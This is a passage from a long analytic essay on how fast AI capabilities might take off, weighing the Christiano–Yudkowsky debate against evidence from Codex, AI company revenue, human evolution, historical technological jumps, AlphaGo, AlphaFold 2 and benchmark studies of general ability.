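Expense is a better explanation for some of the gap. When Ficek and colleagues trained their smaller model with reinforcement learning, it made 16 attempts at each of 64 problems per step. A computer ran all 1,024 programs and rewarded those that passed every test. The model learned from a problem only if some attempts succeeded and others failed. They kept the model from the 39th step, which had gained 1.8 percentage points on the IOI problems. If an expert had needed ten minutes to judge each attempt, as might happen with legal advice, those 39 steps would have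 taken about 6,700 hours of expert time, or more than three working years. Training physical skills is also expensive, because a robot has to make its attempts in real time and can break things. If cost is the obstacle, these abilities should appear first in poor, expensive versions and then improve, as Christiano would expect.

If nobody knows how to build an ability, that ability depends on a missing ingredient, which would support Yudkowsky's view. Learning on the job looks most like such an ability, because demand for it is obvious and companies have spent enormous sums on AI without meeting that demand.

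Even so, a model can seem incapable of a task only because of how people run it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on this test, a set of small games without instructions, until OpenAI changed two settings. The changes let the model keep its reasoning from one move to the next and condense earlier material when there was too much of it. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six with these changes. The memory lasted only within a single game, though, and didn't make the model any better at the next one.

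### The argument about Codex

When Christiano and Yudkowsky talked in September 2021, they used Codex as a test case. Codex was a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on code, and it powered the programming assistant GitHub Copilot. Yudkowsky thought it had "suddenly popped into existence" at a surprisingly high level. Christiano agreed that it was a far better demonstration than anything before it, but thought it still wasn't useful. He expected "crappy coding assistants, and then slightly less crappy coding assistants", which would speed up programming considerably before AI became overwhelmingly powerful.

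Both were partly right about Codex itself. Chen, Tworek and colleagues tested it on short programming problems in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). It solved 28.8 percent on the first attempt, while GPT-3 solved none. But GPT-J, a smaller model that outside researchers had released a few months earlier, solved 11.4 percent.

Christiano guessed that income from Codex would quickly reach a level below $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky declined to predict much. He said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it took a massive leap within two years and programmers adopted it everywhere. They discussed a bet on whether Codex's income would grow smoothly or in jumps, but never settled the terms.

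Christiano's description fitted well for several years. In 2025 METR published a randomised trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, in which 16 programmers working on projects they knew well took 19 percent longer when they could use AI tools. The trial was small and the programmers were unusually expert, but four years after Codex, AI assistants were evidently still poor at some of the work people wanted from them.

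Ability at contest problems had been rising much faster. In about seven months, from May to December 2024, OpenAI's models went from outperforming 11 percent of Codeforces competitors (GPT-4o) to 62 percent (o1-preview), 89 percent (o1) and 99.8 percent (o3). Each model had a weaker predecessor, as Christiano's view requires, but someone who tried an assistant that spring and again the next spring would have missed the models in between.

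Christiano's guess about income was far too low if applied to coding assistants in general. Doubling every year from $10 million in 2022 gives $80 million in 2025, but Anthropic announced in December 2025 that Claude Code, its programming assistant, was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year, about six months after its general release. That looks like a jump for one product, but it is less of one by Christiano's standard, which compares earnings with the cost of development, because Anthropic had raised many billions of dollars by then.

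### Company revenue

Revenue is a rough measure of how useful AI is. As Yudkowsky pointed out when discussing the bet, competition can keep a company's earnings well below the value its customers get. The figures below are annualised, which usually means one month's revenue multiplied by twelve.

OpenAI's chief financial officer said its annual recurring revenue was over $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News (2026), in *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*. It was $6 billion in 2024. The later figures come from press reports. The Business Times put OpenAI's revenue run rate above $40 billion in August 2026, in *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*. At the end of September, Axios cited unnamed sources who put annual recurring revenue close to $70 billion, in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*.

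If revenue had kept growing as it did from 2024 to 2025, OpenAI would have reached nearly $50 billion by the end of September 2026. If the $70 billion figure is accurate, revenue was about 40 percent above that trend, which is a marked acceleration but hardly a jump. Comparing the two press reports suggests a sharper rise of three-quarters in seven weeks, but they may not measure the same thing, and "above $40 billion" may already have been out of date in August.

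Anthropic's growth comes closer to a jump. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said revenue and usage grew at an annualised rate of about eightyfold in the first quarter of 2026, roughly tripling in three months, according to a May report by the French site Clubic. The company had planned its computing capacity for tenfold growth a year, or a little less than a doubling each quarter, so the growth surprised even people who could see the models before anyone else. In August, Reuters reported, citing a single source, that annualised revenue had passed $65 billion (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*).

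If the latest reports are right, the two companies together earn at a rate of about $135 billion a year, which exceeds the $100 billion at which, by Christiano's calculation, the odds should shift markedly towards a slow takeoff. The critic of that calculation could still say that customers are paying for what the models already know how to do. But that is harder to maintain now that the best models, which once solved 5 percent of ARC-AGI-1's puzzles, solve nearly all of them for about fifty cents each.

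## Whether one missing ingredient holds generality back

Developers can make trade-offs to get generality early only if somebody knows how to build it. Nathan Rothschild, probably the richest man in the world, died in 1836 of an infected abscess that a cheap antibiotic would probably cure today. No doctor could have sold him even a weak or expensive form of penicillin, because nobody had discovered it. If generality also needs an undiscovered ingredient, no trade-off will produce it until somebody finds that ingredient, and Christiano's objection fails however much designers want useful systems.

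Christiano doubted that AGI depends on one missing ingredient. He thought such ingredients were rare in the history of technology and that past applications of AI had depended relatively little on key insights. He asked people who disagreed for historical examples. Yudkowsky's examples, recorded in Yudkowsky and Christiano, include humans and chimpanzees, nuclear weapons, the Wright brothers, and the DeepMind systems AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2.

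Yudkowsky argues that a system with 19 of 20 critical insights need not have 95 percent of the ability. It would have 95 percent if each insight added an equal share, but if the system works only with all 20, it has no ability until someone supplies the last one.

Finding the last missing ingredient doesn't always have a sudden effect. Alexander Fleming noticed penicillin in 1928, but in 1941 doctors in Oxford still had so little of it that one of their first patients began to recover and then died after it ran out. A missing ingredient leads to a fast takeoff only if the first systems with it are already powerful or become so very quickly.

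### Chimpanzees and humans

The main evidence that general intelligence has a missing ingredient comes from human evolution. The argument goes as follows:

1. Chimpanzee and human brains are very similar.
2. The two lineages separated recently, by the standards of evolution.
3. Humans have achieved vastly more than chimpanzees.
4. So a small change to a chimpanzee-like brain can lead to a vast gain in achievement.
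5. So a small change to an AI system might do the same.

| | Chimpanzee | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Brain volume | About 400 cm³ | About 1,350 cm³ |
| Neurons in the whole brain | About 28 billion | About 86 billion |
| Neurons in the cerebral cortex | About 7 billion | About 16 billion |

The human neuron counts come from the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues, who also estimated the chimpanzee's total from how brains scale across primates. Human and chimpanzee brains have the same main parts, and the human brain is about three times as large. Size alone can't explain the difference, since an African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, though fewer than 6 billion of them are in its cortex.

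The human and chimpanzee lineages split roughly six or seven million years ago, so the threefold difference in brain size arose in the last 0.2 percent of the history of life. That difference is large for two closely related mammals but small by the standards of AI, where developers have often made a model ten times the size of the last one.

The difference also arose in stages. *Homo erectus*, which appeared nearly two million years ago, had a brain between the two in size and made stone hand axes for more than a million years. Yudkowsky calls it "a slightly worse human", but it had far less effect on the world than modern humans have had.

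Christiano replies that evolution selected for survival and reproduction, both of which chimpanzees manage, while AI designers select for usefulness. AI Impacts goes further, suggesting that selection for humanlike success could have produced animals with chimpanzee-sized brains that were like humans but somewhat less capable.

Some fossil evidence supports this. *Homo floresiensis*, a human species about a metre tall that lived on the Indonesian island of Flores until roughly 50,000 years ago, had a brain of a little over 400 cm³ and apparently made stone tools. That suggests some humanlike ability can fit in a brain as small as a chimpanzee's. There is no evidence that *H. floresiensis* had language or science, so the fossils are little help in judging whether a brain that small could support either.

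Yudkowsky agrees that people who optimise for generality should expect a somewhat different curve from evolution's. But he thinks human evolution still shows what is possible. Evolution adds a few genes at a time, and each addition has to help with the life the animal already leads. It improved brains for making hand axes and outwitting rivals, and those brains turned out to be able to build nuclear power stations. He concludes that some fairly small addition to a chimpanzee-like mind must make it competent in a huge range of fields at once.

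He also sketches what this might mean for AI. Chimpanzees have perception, imagination, concepts, and memory for events and skills. Suppose humans have all this plus an ability to reflect on their own thinking. An AI team that had built the other parts might then get a general mind by adding reflection, and could scale it up by buying more chips. Evolution could not scale up brains as easily, because a larger brain needs more food and makes birth more dangerous.

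This is a good argument that such an ingredient could exist, but it doesn't show that AI lacks it or that developers will find it late. Yudkowsky himself grants that people might build other kinds of mind first and that these might "hang around for a few years".

### How much one case can prove

Christiano also argued that the human leap is limited evidence that intelligence is prone to jumps. Suppose someone thinks evolution had a 50 percent chance of producing such a leap by accident, even if intelligence improves smoothly whenever designers aim for it. Learning about the leap can then at most double the odds they give to intelligence being prone to jumps. A 20 percent chance, or odds of one to four, would rise to at most 33 percent, or odds of one to two.

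Yudkowsky replied that a theory that explains away the main contrary example often deserves a low prior probability. If the chance of an accidental leap was only 5 percent, the odds against the theory could rise twentyfold, from 1:4 to 5:1, or 83 percent. People can therefore draw quite different conclusions from the same fossils and brains, depending on how natural Christiano's explanation seemed to them beforehand.

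The blog post *Continuing the takeoffs debate* divides Christiano's reply into two claims. One is that human progress would have been much less abrupt if evolution had selected for the ability to accumulate culture all along. The other is that people, unlike evolution, will continually optimise for whatever makes their AI systems more capable.

The second claim can't rest only on researchers wanting better systems, because they can still overlook easy improvements. In 2022 Takeshi Kojima and colleagues found that adding the words "Let's think step by step" raised one GPT-3 model's score on a set of arithmetic problems from 18 to 79 percent. Researchers had been using GPT-3 for nearly two years, and any of them could have typed that sentence. It helped much less on some other kinds of problem, so it was not the missing ingredient for general intelligence.

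### Culture as the explanation

The chimpanzee argument assumes that humans achieved more because each human is much cleverer than a chimpanzee. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues instead, in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), that people succeed mainly because they learn from one another and keep what earlier generations discovered.

Henrich discusses an experiment by Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007), who gave the same set of tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and children aged two and a half. On tests about the physical world, such as tracking hidden objects and judging quantities, the children and the chimpanzees both scored about 68 percent. On social tests, which included learning a solution by watching someone else, the children scored about 74 percent and the chimpanzees about 36 percent. Older children would have done better on the physical tests too, but they would also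 have had years of teaching.

He also describes what happens to clever adults without the right culture. In 1861 the explorers Burke and Wills starved in the Australian interior, although Aboriginal people lived there and gave them food. The explorers ate nardoo, a fern that the local people knew how to make safe, but they didn't prepare it properly and it probably weakened them.

Small differences in how well people learn from one another could lead to large differences in how many techniques a population knows. Suppose each generation invents ten techniques and forgets half of those it inherits. The number of known techniques levels off at 20. If each generation forgets only 1 percent, the number eventually reaches 1,000, although nobody has become more inventive. It gets halfway there in about 70 generations, or less than 2,000 years, which would look instantaneous in the fossil record.

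*Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, by the AI researcher Quintin Pope, argues that the leap from chimpanzees to humans happened for reasons specific to evolution. (A "sharp left turn" is a sudden gain in an AI's capabilities.) For most of the history of life, nearly everything an animal learned died with it, and only genes carried information forward. Culture removed that obstacle. AI developers never faced it in the same form, because they train their models directly on the written record of human culture. On this view, the human leap is weaker evidence about what would happen to a single AI system.

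But culture may itself depend on a missing ingredient. In the mid-twentieth century, psychologists raised a chimpanzee called Viki in their home like a child, and after years of training she could say about four words. Chimpanzees are poorly suited to speech, and others later learned many more signs, but none went on to learn science from people. Some difference between human and chimpanzee brains must let humans absorb culture. Henrich also thinks that culture had a threshold, since a larger brain for learning from others is a net advantage only when others know plenty worth learning.

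Today's models have absorbed more culture than any person has, which suggests that they already have much of what chimpanzees lack. They are worse than people at retaining what they learn during use, so continual learning is still a plausible missing ingredient. The cultural explanation therefore still allows for a jump, but it makes an undiscovered trick of pure reasoning a less likely cause.

### Ordinary people and von Neumann

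Another version of the argument compares humans with one another. John von Neumann made major contributions to mathematics, quantum physics, economics and computing. His brain must have been very similar to an ordinary person's, and no evolutionary time separates the two. If such a small difference in brains can produce such a large difference in ability, a slight improvement to an AI near human level might turn it from a mediocre researcher into a great one.

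AI Impacts discusses the general form of this argument, that small differences in brain size might account for large differences in abilities such as developing new physical theories. Among people, however, a 2015 review by Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues found a correlation of only about 0.24 between brain size and intelligence test scores, so size accounts for roughly 6 percent of the variation. AI Impacts also makes much the same point as Christiano, that if more hardware brought outsized gains, developers would already be using a great deal of it.

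Von Neumann is also a poor example of a missing ingredient. Geneticists have found that a very large number of genetic variants affect intelligence, each only slightly, so he probably had an unusually good combination of common variants. His achievements may exaggerate the difference in ability between him and his peers, because the first person to prove a theorem gets nearly all the credit, even if someone else would have proved it a year later.

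The comparison does fit Yudkowsky's point that the village idiot and Einstein are close together on the scale of intelligence. If they are, steady progress could carry AI through the human range quickly, even if no single ingredient is missing.

### How often technologies jump

Christiano's claim that such ingredients are rare is partly a claim about history, which AI Impacts tried to check. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) collected data on 38 trends, such as the height of the tallest building and the speed of messages across the Atlantic. It extrapolated each trend from past data and measured a jump by how many years of progress at the previous rate it equaled.

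For example, suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by two a year. If it is now 800, it has risen by a hundred years of progress at the old rate in five years, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts called a jump *large* if it was at least a hundred years, and *robust* if the earlier trend was clear enough to show that the new value clearly departed from it. Ten events met both conditions.

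| Event | What jumped | Approximate size in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | More than 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, First World War | Altitude reached | 227 |
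| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of bridge span | More than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power by weight | 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload | 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

Several of these had little to do with a new insight. The *Great Eastern* was simply a huge ship, and it lost money for years. The Paris Gun could send a shell 25 miles up, but it was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) found more jumps in product features, such as size, than in measures closer to what people wanted from the products. This fits Christiano's view that usefulness changes more smoothly than other properties.

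Penicillin is not on AI Impacts' list. AI Impacts found no jump of even ten years' progress in reducing American deaths from syphilis, one of the main diseases penicillin treats, because doctors already had a fairly effective, though much more unpleasant, drug.

Large, robust jumps appeared in 32 percent of the trends. In an average trend they occurred at a rate of about 0.1 percent a year and accounted for 14 percent of all progress. Grace said this was more than she had expected. Because the researchers had looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, the figures are at best a loose upper limit for technology in general.

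Jumps can have a low yearly rate and still account for a sizable share of progress. Suppose a measure rises by one point a year for 86 years and then by 14 points in the next. The jump takes up about 1 percent of the time, but a threshold placed at random on the scale has a 14 percent chance of falling inside it. The 14 percent figure is therefore more relevant to whether AI will cross the human level during a jump.

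Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem in *A prior for technological discontinuities*. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, read about each, and judged that 19 had a jump, 13 might have had one and 18 probably hadn't. He called 12 of the jumps big, or 24 percent of the sample. Assuming a third of these would pass AI Impacts' stricter tests, he estimated that about one technology in ten has a large, robust jump at some point.

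For AI he raised this to about 30 percent, with a 2 percent chance of a jump each year if AI is the kind of technology that jumps. That gives about a 5 percent chance in any one decade. He said he had not made the adjustment in a principled way, and his classification also depended heavily on his own judgement.

Measuring jumps in years could miss enormous and dangerous changes in AI, because AI improves so fast. In the comments on Sempere's post, one reader imagined a secret project that spent ten thousand times as much as any other AI project. At the rate the computation used in AI was then growing, the project would have been slightly less than four years ahead of the trend. AI Impacts' method would not count that as even a moderate jump, which has to be at least ten years.

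Another commenter thought that looking for smooth curves missed the point, because specialists may see a number rise for years without anyone else knowing what it means. Large ships may have improved steadily in Europe, for example, but to the Aztecs they appeared suddenly.

### The disputed inventions

Nuclear weapons are the best historical example of a missing ingredient. According to Grace, explosives went from about half to about twice the power of TNT, weight for weight, over roughly a thousand years. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful. No amount of spending on chemical explosives could have achieved this, because nuclear weapons get their energy from a different source. Physicists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the United States used the bomb less than seven years later.

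Even so, usefulness jumped less than explosive power did. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, and AI Impacts found no clear evidence that the first nuclear weapons produced a given explosion more cheaply than conventional explosives. The jump in power still mattered a great deal, because one aeroplane could now destroy a city.

The nuclear pile in Chicago, which came before the bomb, is a less clear example. Yudkowsky points out that an almost-critical pile existed an hour before the critical one and was useless as a source of power. The critical pile was useless for power at first too, because it ran at about half a watt. Nothing could have replaced fission, but once Enrico Fermi's team had it, they approached the threshold gradually. They had built many smaller piles and measured the neutrons as they added layers to this one, so they knew roughly when it would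 become critical.

The Wright brothers seem to support Yudkowsky even more clearly, because a better-funded rival had failed. The scientist Samuel Langley had $50,000 from the War Department, and his aeroplane fell into the Potomac nine days before the Wrights flew in December 1903. The Wrights spent perhaps a thousand dollars of their own. They concentrated on control and tested wings in a wind tunnel. Sempere rates their jump as big in a table he posted under *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism*.

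The Wright brothers' first flight lasted 12 seconds and was of little use to anyone. In a discussion with Ngo and colleagues, Christiano is quoted as saying that the Flyer had to become much better before it was important, and that aviation became more like an industry as this happened. In AI Impacts' data on airspeed records from 1903 to 1976, the only jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate came in 1956.

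Grace explains the later jump in transatlantic travel by a threshold, the range an aeroplane needed to cross the ocean. The first Flyer's top speed was about 30 miles an hour, roughly that of the record-holding liners of 1909, so it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships if it could have made the crossing. By the time aeroplanes had the range, in 1919, they were about four times as fast as the liners, so years of progress in speed affected the transatlantic record all at once.

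AI could follow the same pattern if generality came late, after developers had spent years improving narrower skills. People could have predicted the change in crossing times by following the speed and range of aeroplanes, but not by looking only at crossing times.

### AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2

AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, was far stronger than earlier programs. In the paper that introduced it, DeepMind rated the single-machine version at about 2,890 and the best rival program at about 1,930, a gap at which the stronger player should win more than 99 percent of games. Yudkowsky says that AlphaGo contained little new technology but still broke the trend.

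Christiano attributes AlphaGo's jump in strength to spending. Individual programmers and small teams had written the earlier Go programs before DeepMind, a large laboratory, took up the problem. He thought AlphaGo was only a few years ahead of where Go programs would otherwise have been. Computing power during play can't explain most of the jump, since the version that ran on many machines scored only about 250 points more than the single-machine version. But DeepMind had also spent far more on research and training than the earlier teams. AlphaGo's main components, tree search and neural networks that predict good moves, already existed. AlphaGo is therefore better evidence that a well-funded newcomer can move far ahead in a neglected field than that Go needed one missing insight.

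AlphaFold 2 is harder for Christiano to explain. Predicting protein shapes was already an important scientific problem, and many groups competed at it every two years. On the hardest proteins, the best group's median score rose from just under 60 out of 100 in 2018, when the first AlphaFold won, to 87 in 2020 with AlphaFold 2. Yudkowsky credits DeepMind's unusual ability to combine many pieces into one complicated system.

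If he is right, no single missing ingredient explains this jump. DeepMind's own tests support this, since removing the new components one at a time usually reduced accuracy only a little. Christiano guessed in 2021 that AlphaFold 2's value was probably fairly small. That guess now looks too low, at least for science, since biologists use it routinely and two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. However, within eight months of the competition, a university group published a system whose accuracy came close to AlphaFold 2's.

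Yudkowsky and Christiano also discussed whether an ingredient would show up in the usual measurements. Christiano did not think that the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, caused much of a jump on the tasks people were measuring when it appeared. He said researchers only later began to test the tasks on which it helped most. Yudkowsky answered that the decisive AI technology might start the same way, with no large gain on existing tests but much faster progress on some task that few people were watching.

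### Other reasons to expect a jump

AI Impacts lists eleven arguments for a jump. Two are about brains, one is about uneven skills, and one is about competition with humans. The table summarises the other seven and the group's replies.

| Argument | Why AI might jump | AI Impacts' reply |
|---|---|---|
| One algorithm | Intelligence may be simple enough to discover in one step | People have invented many simple things without jumps |
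| Intelligence explosion | AI improves AI, so progress feeds on itself | Feedback loops are common but rarely come to dominate |
| Deployment scaling | Developers can copy the first AGI many times | The copies replace slightly worse software, which also had many copies |
| Train versus test | Finding and training an AGI takes far more computation than running one | The same reply applies |
| Starting high | A new kind of machine may be very good from the start | A broader measure would usually show earlier progress |
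| AlphaZero | One system learned several games at a superhuman level | The group had not checked whether this was a jump, or whether anyone had tried before |
| Payoff thresholds | A small gain in ability may be worth a great deal | Developers will spend more to reach the threshold, which uses up much of the gain |

Only the one-algorithm argument is directly about a missing ingredient. AI Impacts would find it compelling if they had strong reason to think that intelligence was unusually simple among inventions, and if very simple inventions tended to cause jumps. They also point out that people may already have the algorithm in deep learning and need only more hardware. The arguments about copying and training depend on some other jump happening first. Copying and training could then make that jump much larger, since a developer with one powerful system could soon run thousands.

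### A simple core or many small advances

The strongest recent case for a missing ingredient is *Foom & Doom* (2025), by Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain works. He expects superintelligence to come from a new approach to AI, different from language models, with a "simple(ish) core of intelligence". His evidence for such a core is the human cortex, which he thinks runs a fairly uniform learning algorithm. He also points out that human brains, which all share the same basic design, invented language, mathematics and technology without anyone to copy.

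Byrnes thinks this approach would give little warning. Language models learn by imitating what people have written, so even a weak one can be useful. A system that doesn't imitate has to work things out for itself. Early on, it might learn to do what a toddler or a mouse does, which few customers would pay for. By the time it could do anything commercially impressive, it would already have most of what it needed to go far beyond people.

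He guesses that getting from the first clearly relevant system of this kind to superintelligence would take between zero and thirty person-years of research. Thirty person-years is three years of work for a team of ten, or less than four months for a team of a hundred. He also expects the new approach to need surprisingly little computation, so a shortage of money or chips would not slow progress much. Takeoff would then be very fast even if the AI never improved its own design.

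One objection is that somebody should have found so valuable an approach by now. Byrnes concedes that very profitable breakthroughs seldom go undiscovered for years, but he says it does happen, as with wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem whose million-dollar prize nobody had claimed, which shows that a reward doesn't guarantee an answer. But suitcases and Bitcoin changed the world slowly. More than a year after Bitcoin began, 10,000 bitcoins bought two pizzas. These examples show that people can overlook a good idea for a long time, but Byrnes also needs the idea to have sudden effects once someone finds it.

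Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind reach the opposite conclusion in their safety plan. They argue that jumps have been rare in other technologies, and that many groups work on many lines of research in parallel, which smooths out overall progress. They also consider specific proposals for how a future jump might happen and think them unlikely.

The argument about parallel research works if no single line matters too much. Suppose a hundred teams each have a 20 percent chance of making an equally valuable advance in a given year. Most years will bring between 12 and 28 advances. But if one team's advance would be worth a thousand of the others, overall progress depends mostly on when that team succeeds, and the other ninety-nine barely smooth it. The argument therefore can't refute Byrnes by itself, since he thinks one line of research is worth far more than the rest. The base rate does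 count against him, but how much depends on how closely one thinks intelligence resembles bridges and ships.

Language models also raise a problem for Christiano's objection that he did not have to consider in 2018. A new approach now has to compete with systems that already write, program and answer questions well. If it starts out worse at all of these, customers have no reason to buy it until it overtakes the existing systems, just as early aeroplanes had no effect on the transatlantic record. In 2021 Christiano accepted that a faster-improving competitor can bring a very large gain, but he bet that developers would usually deploy it while it was still slightly worse than the existing technology, not after it was far ahead. That seems likely if the new approach is better at even one thing that people will pay for. Byrnes's scenario requires that it have no such advantage until it is close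 to surpassing existing systems at everything.

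## How AI abilities have passed the human level so far

AI reaches human level at different times in different abilities. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, but language models that can win programming contests still remember little from one session to the next. This is evidence against the shrinking-handicap argument, which depends on the distance between AI and people being one quantity that falls to zero. If it were, AI would reach human level at everything at about the same time.

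### One general factor

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarise this with a *general factor*, a single number estimated from the correlations between test scores. AI researchers have looked for a similar factor in language models, usually with *principal component analysis*. This method finds the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then the sum that accounts for the most of what remains, and so on. If the first sum accounted for all the variation, one number would predict a model's score on every test.

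Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, analysed 77 models' scores on tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and truthfulness. The first component, a weighted average of all the tests, accounted for nearly 80 percent of the variation in scores. Adding a second component that emphasised mathematics and coding, and a third that mostly reflected programming, brought the total to about 97 percent. Within a family of similar models, the first component rose by about the same amount with every tenfold increase in training computation. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), predictions from these components were more accurate than predictions from computation or model size.

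On this evidence the handicap looks like nearly one quantity, but a larger set of tests gave a weaker result. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, drew on a collection of 39 benchmarks. It found that the first component accounted for only about half of the variation in scores. It also found a second component, of borderline statistical significance. Models that scored high on it were good at operating computers and carrying out long tasks, but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

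Some other studies have found one factor, and others have found three. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the disagreement to the models under test changing over time and the sets of tests being too narrow.

Comparing models from different years also inflates the general factor. Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories, such as mathematics and coding. But a model from 2025 beats one from 2019 at almost everything, so scores on benchmarks that cover many years will correlate even if the abilities they measure are unrelated. Similarly, among children aged five to fifteen, the taller ones know more words because they are older, but among ten-year-olds height barely predicts vocabulary.

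Epoch offers two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and developers have to invest in each, but they invest in all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds. Epoch takes Claude's profile as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. The handicap would be a single quantity only in the deep world, because in the contingent world each ability reaches human level whenever developers have invested enough in it.

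A strong general factor doesn't establish generality. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that psychologists use "general intelligence" to describe correlations between abilities, not simply the number of abilities. A calculator that is quick at addition is probably quick at multiplication too, so calculators might have a strong general factor even though they can't write a letter.

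Principal component analysis cannot detect an ability that every model lacks, because it only picks up differences between models. If all 77 models had scored zero on a test of long-term memory, that test would have added nothing to the variation between them, and the first component would still have accounted for nearly 80 percent of it. People don't fit on the models' scale either. Most people find abstract visual puzzles easy and do about as well as chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models have shown the opposite pattern, so no single number can rank people and models correctly on both.

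### Ten abilities scored separately

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with a well-educated adult one ability at a time. It uses ten broad abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists built from more than a century of statistical work on human test scores. Each ability is worth 10 points, so an AI that matched the adult in all ten would score 100.

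| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total score more than doubled in less than two and a half years, but three of the ten abilities, including storing new memories, did not improve. In a typical memory storage task, the AI must summarise the ending of a draft novel that the user showed it the day before. Neither model could do such tasks to any useful extent. Both also scored zero for avoiding *hallucinations*, or confident false statements, which is part of retrieving memories.

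If models still could not store memories by early 2029, their total would be at most 90, even if they had mastered the other nine abilities. Extrapolating the total would give 100 by then. Hendrycks and colleagues use this example to show how their total could mislead, since such a system would have "amnesia" despite its high score. They recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

Two papers criticize adding up the scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that an average can hide a complete lack of ability in one area behind excellent performance in another. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) asks whether a system that retains nothing between sessions can be generally intelligent.

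How far GPT-5 falls short of the adult depends on how its ten scores are averaged. It falls 43 percent short by the ordinary average. The gap is 100 percent by the geometric average, which multiplies the scores together and takes the tenth root, because one of the scores is zero. Neither figure is correct in general, because how far one ability can make up for another depends on the job. For example, a translator of short letters needs much less memory of last month than a project manager does.

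Developers have found ways to use a model's strong abilities to make up for its weak ones, which Hendrycks and colleagues call "capability contortions". A model that cannot remember a company's software can reread all of it at the start of every session, if it can take in enough text at once. This takes a lot of computation, and it fails for work that depends on weeks of accumulated experience. Web search helps a model whose own recall is unreliable. These substitutes make a model more useful, but they also make its underlying strengths and weaknesses harder to see.

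The scores are now old. In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. The paper *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still took its figures from these scores.

### Human level at the weakest ability

Newer models' abilities are uneven too. In April 2026 the strongest version of GPT-5.5 set a record on Epoch's index of general capability. Shortly afterwards, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 percent on ARC-AGI-3, the set of small games without instructions, all of which people can solve. In the same year Nvidia's specialised language models unofficially outscored every human contestant at the informatics Olympiad.

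Suppose an AI has three abilities, rated 130, 100 and 60 on a scale where 100 is human level, and each improves by ten points a year. The weakest reaches human level after four years, when the other two are at 170 and 140. An AI whose weakest ability has just reached human level is therefore far above people at most things, and has been above them at some for years.

This counts against the argument's first premise, that weak AI is like a person with a handicap, but its effect on the conclusion is less clear. The long period in which AI is superhuman at some tasks and poor at others gives people plenty of warning. The system at the end of that period is also much more capable than "human-level" suggests. The size of the difference depends on whether the stronger abilities keep improving while the weakest catches up. For instance, a model that already knows nearly everything in its textbooks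 may have little textbook knowledge left to gain.

This unevenness also helps to explain why people disagree about whether AGI exists, since each side can point to abilities that support its view. On 6 September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived, referring to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who helped create the ten-ability definition, answered within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* described Huang's claim as closer to marketing than measurement, but it also criticised Marcus for using a list of requirements that went beyond human level.

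### The time taken to cross the human range

Even if AI reaches human level at different tasks at different times, it might go from the bottom to the top of the human range very quickly on each task. AI Impacts has estimated how long this took for several tasks.

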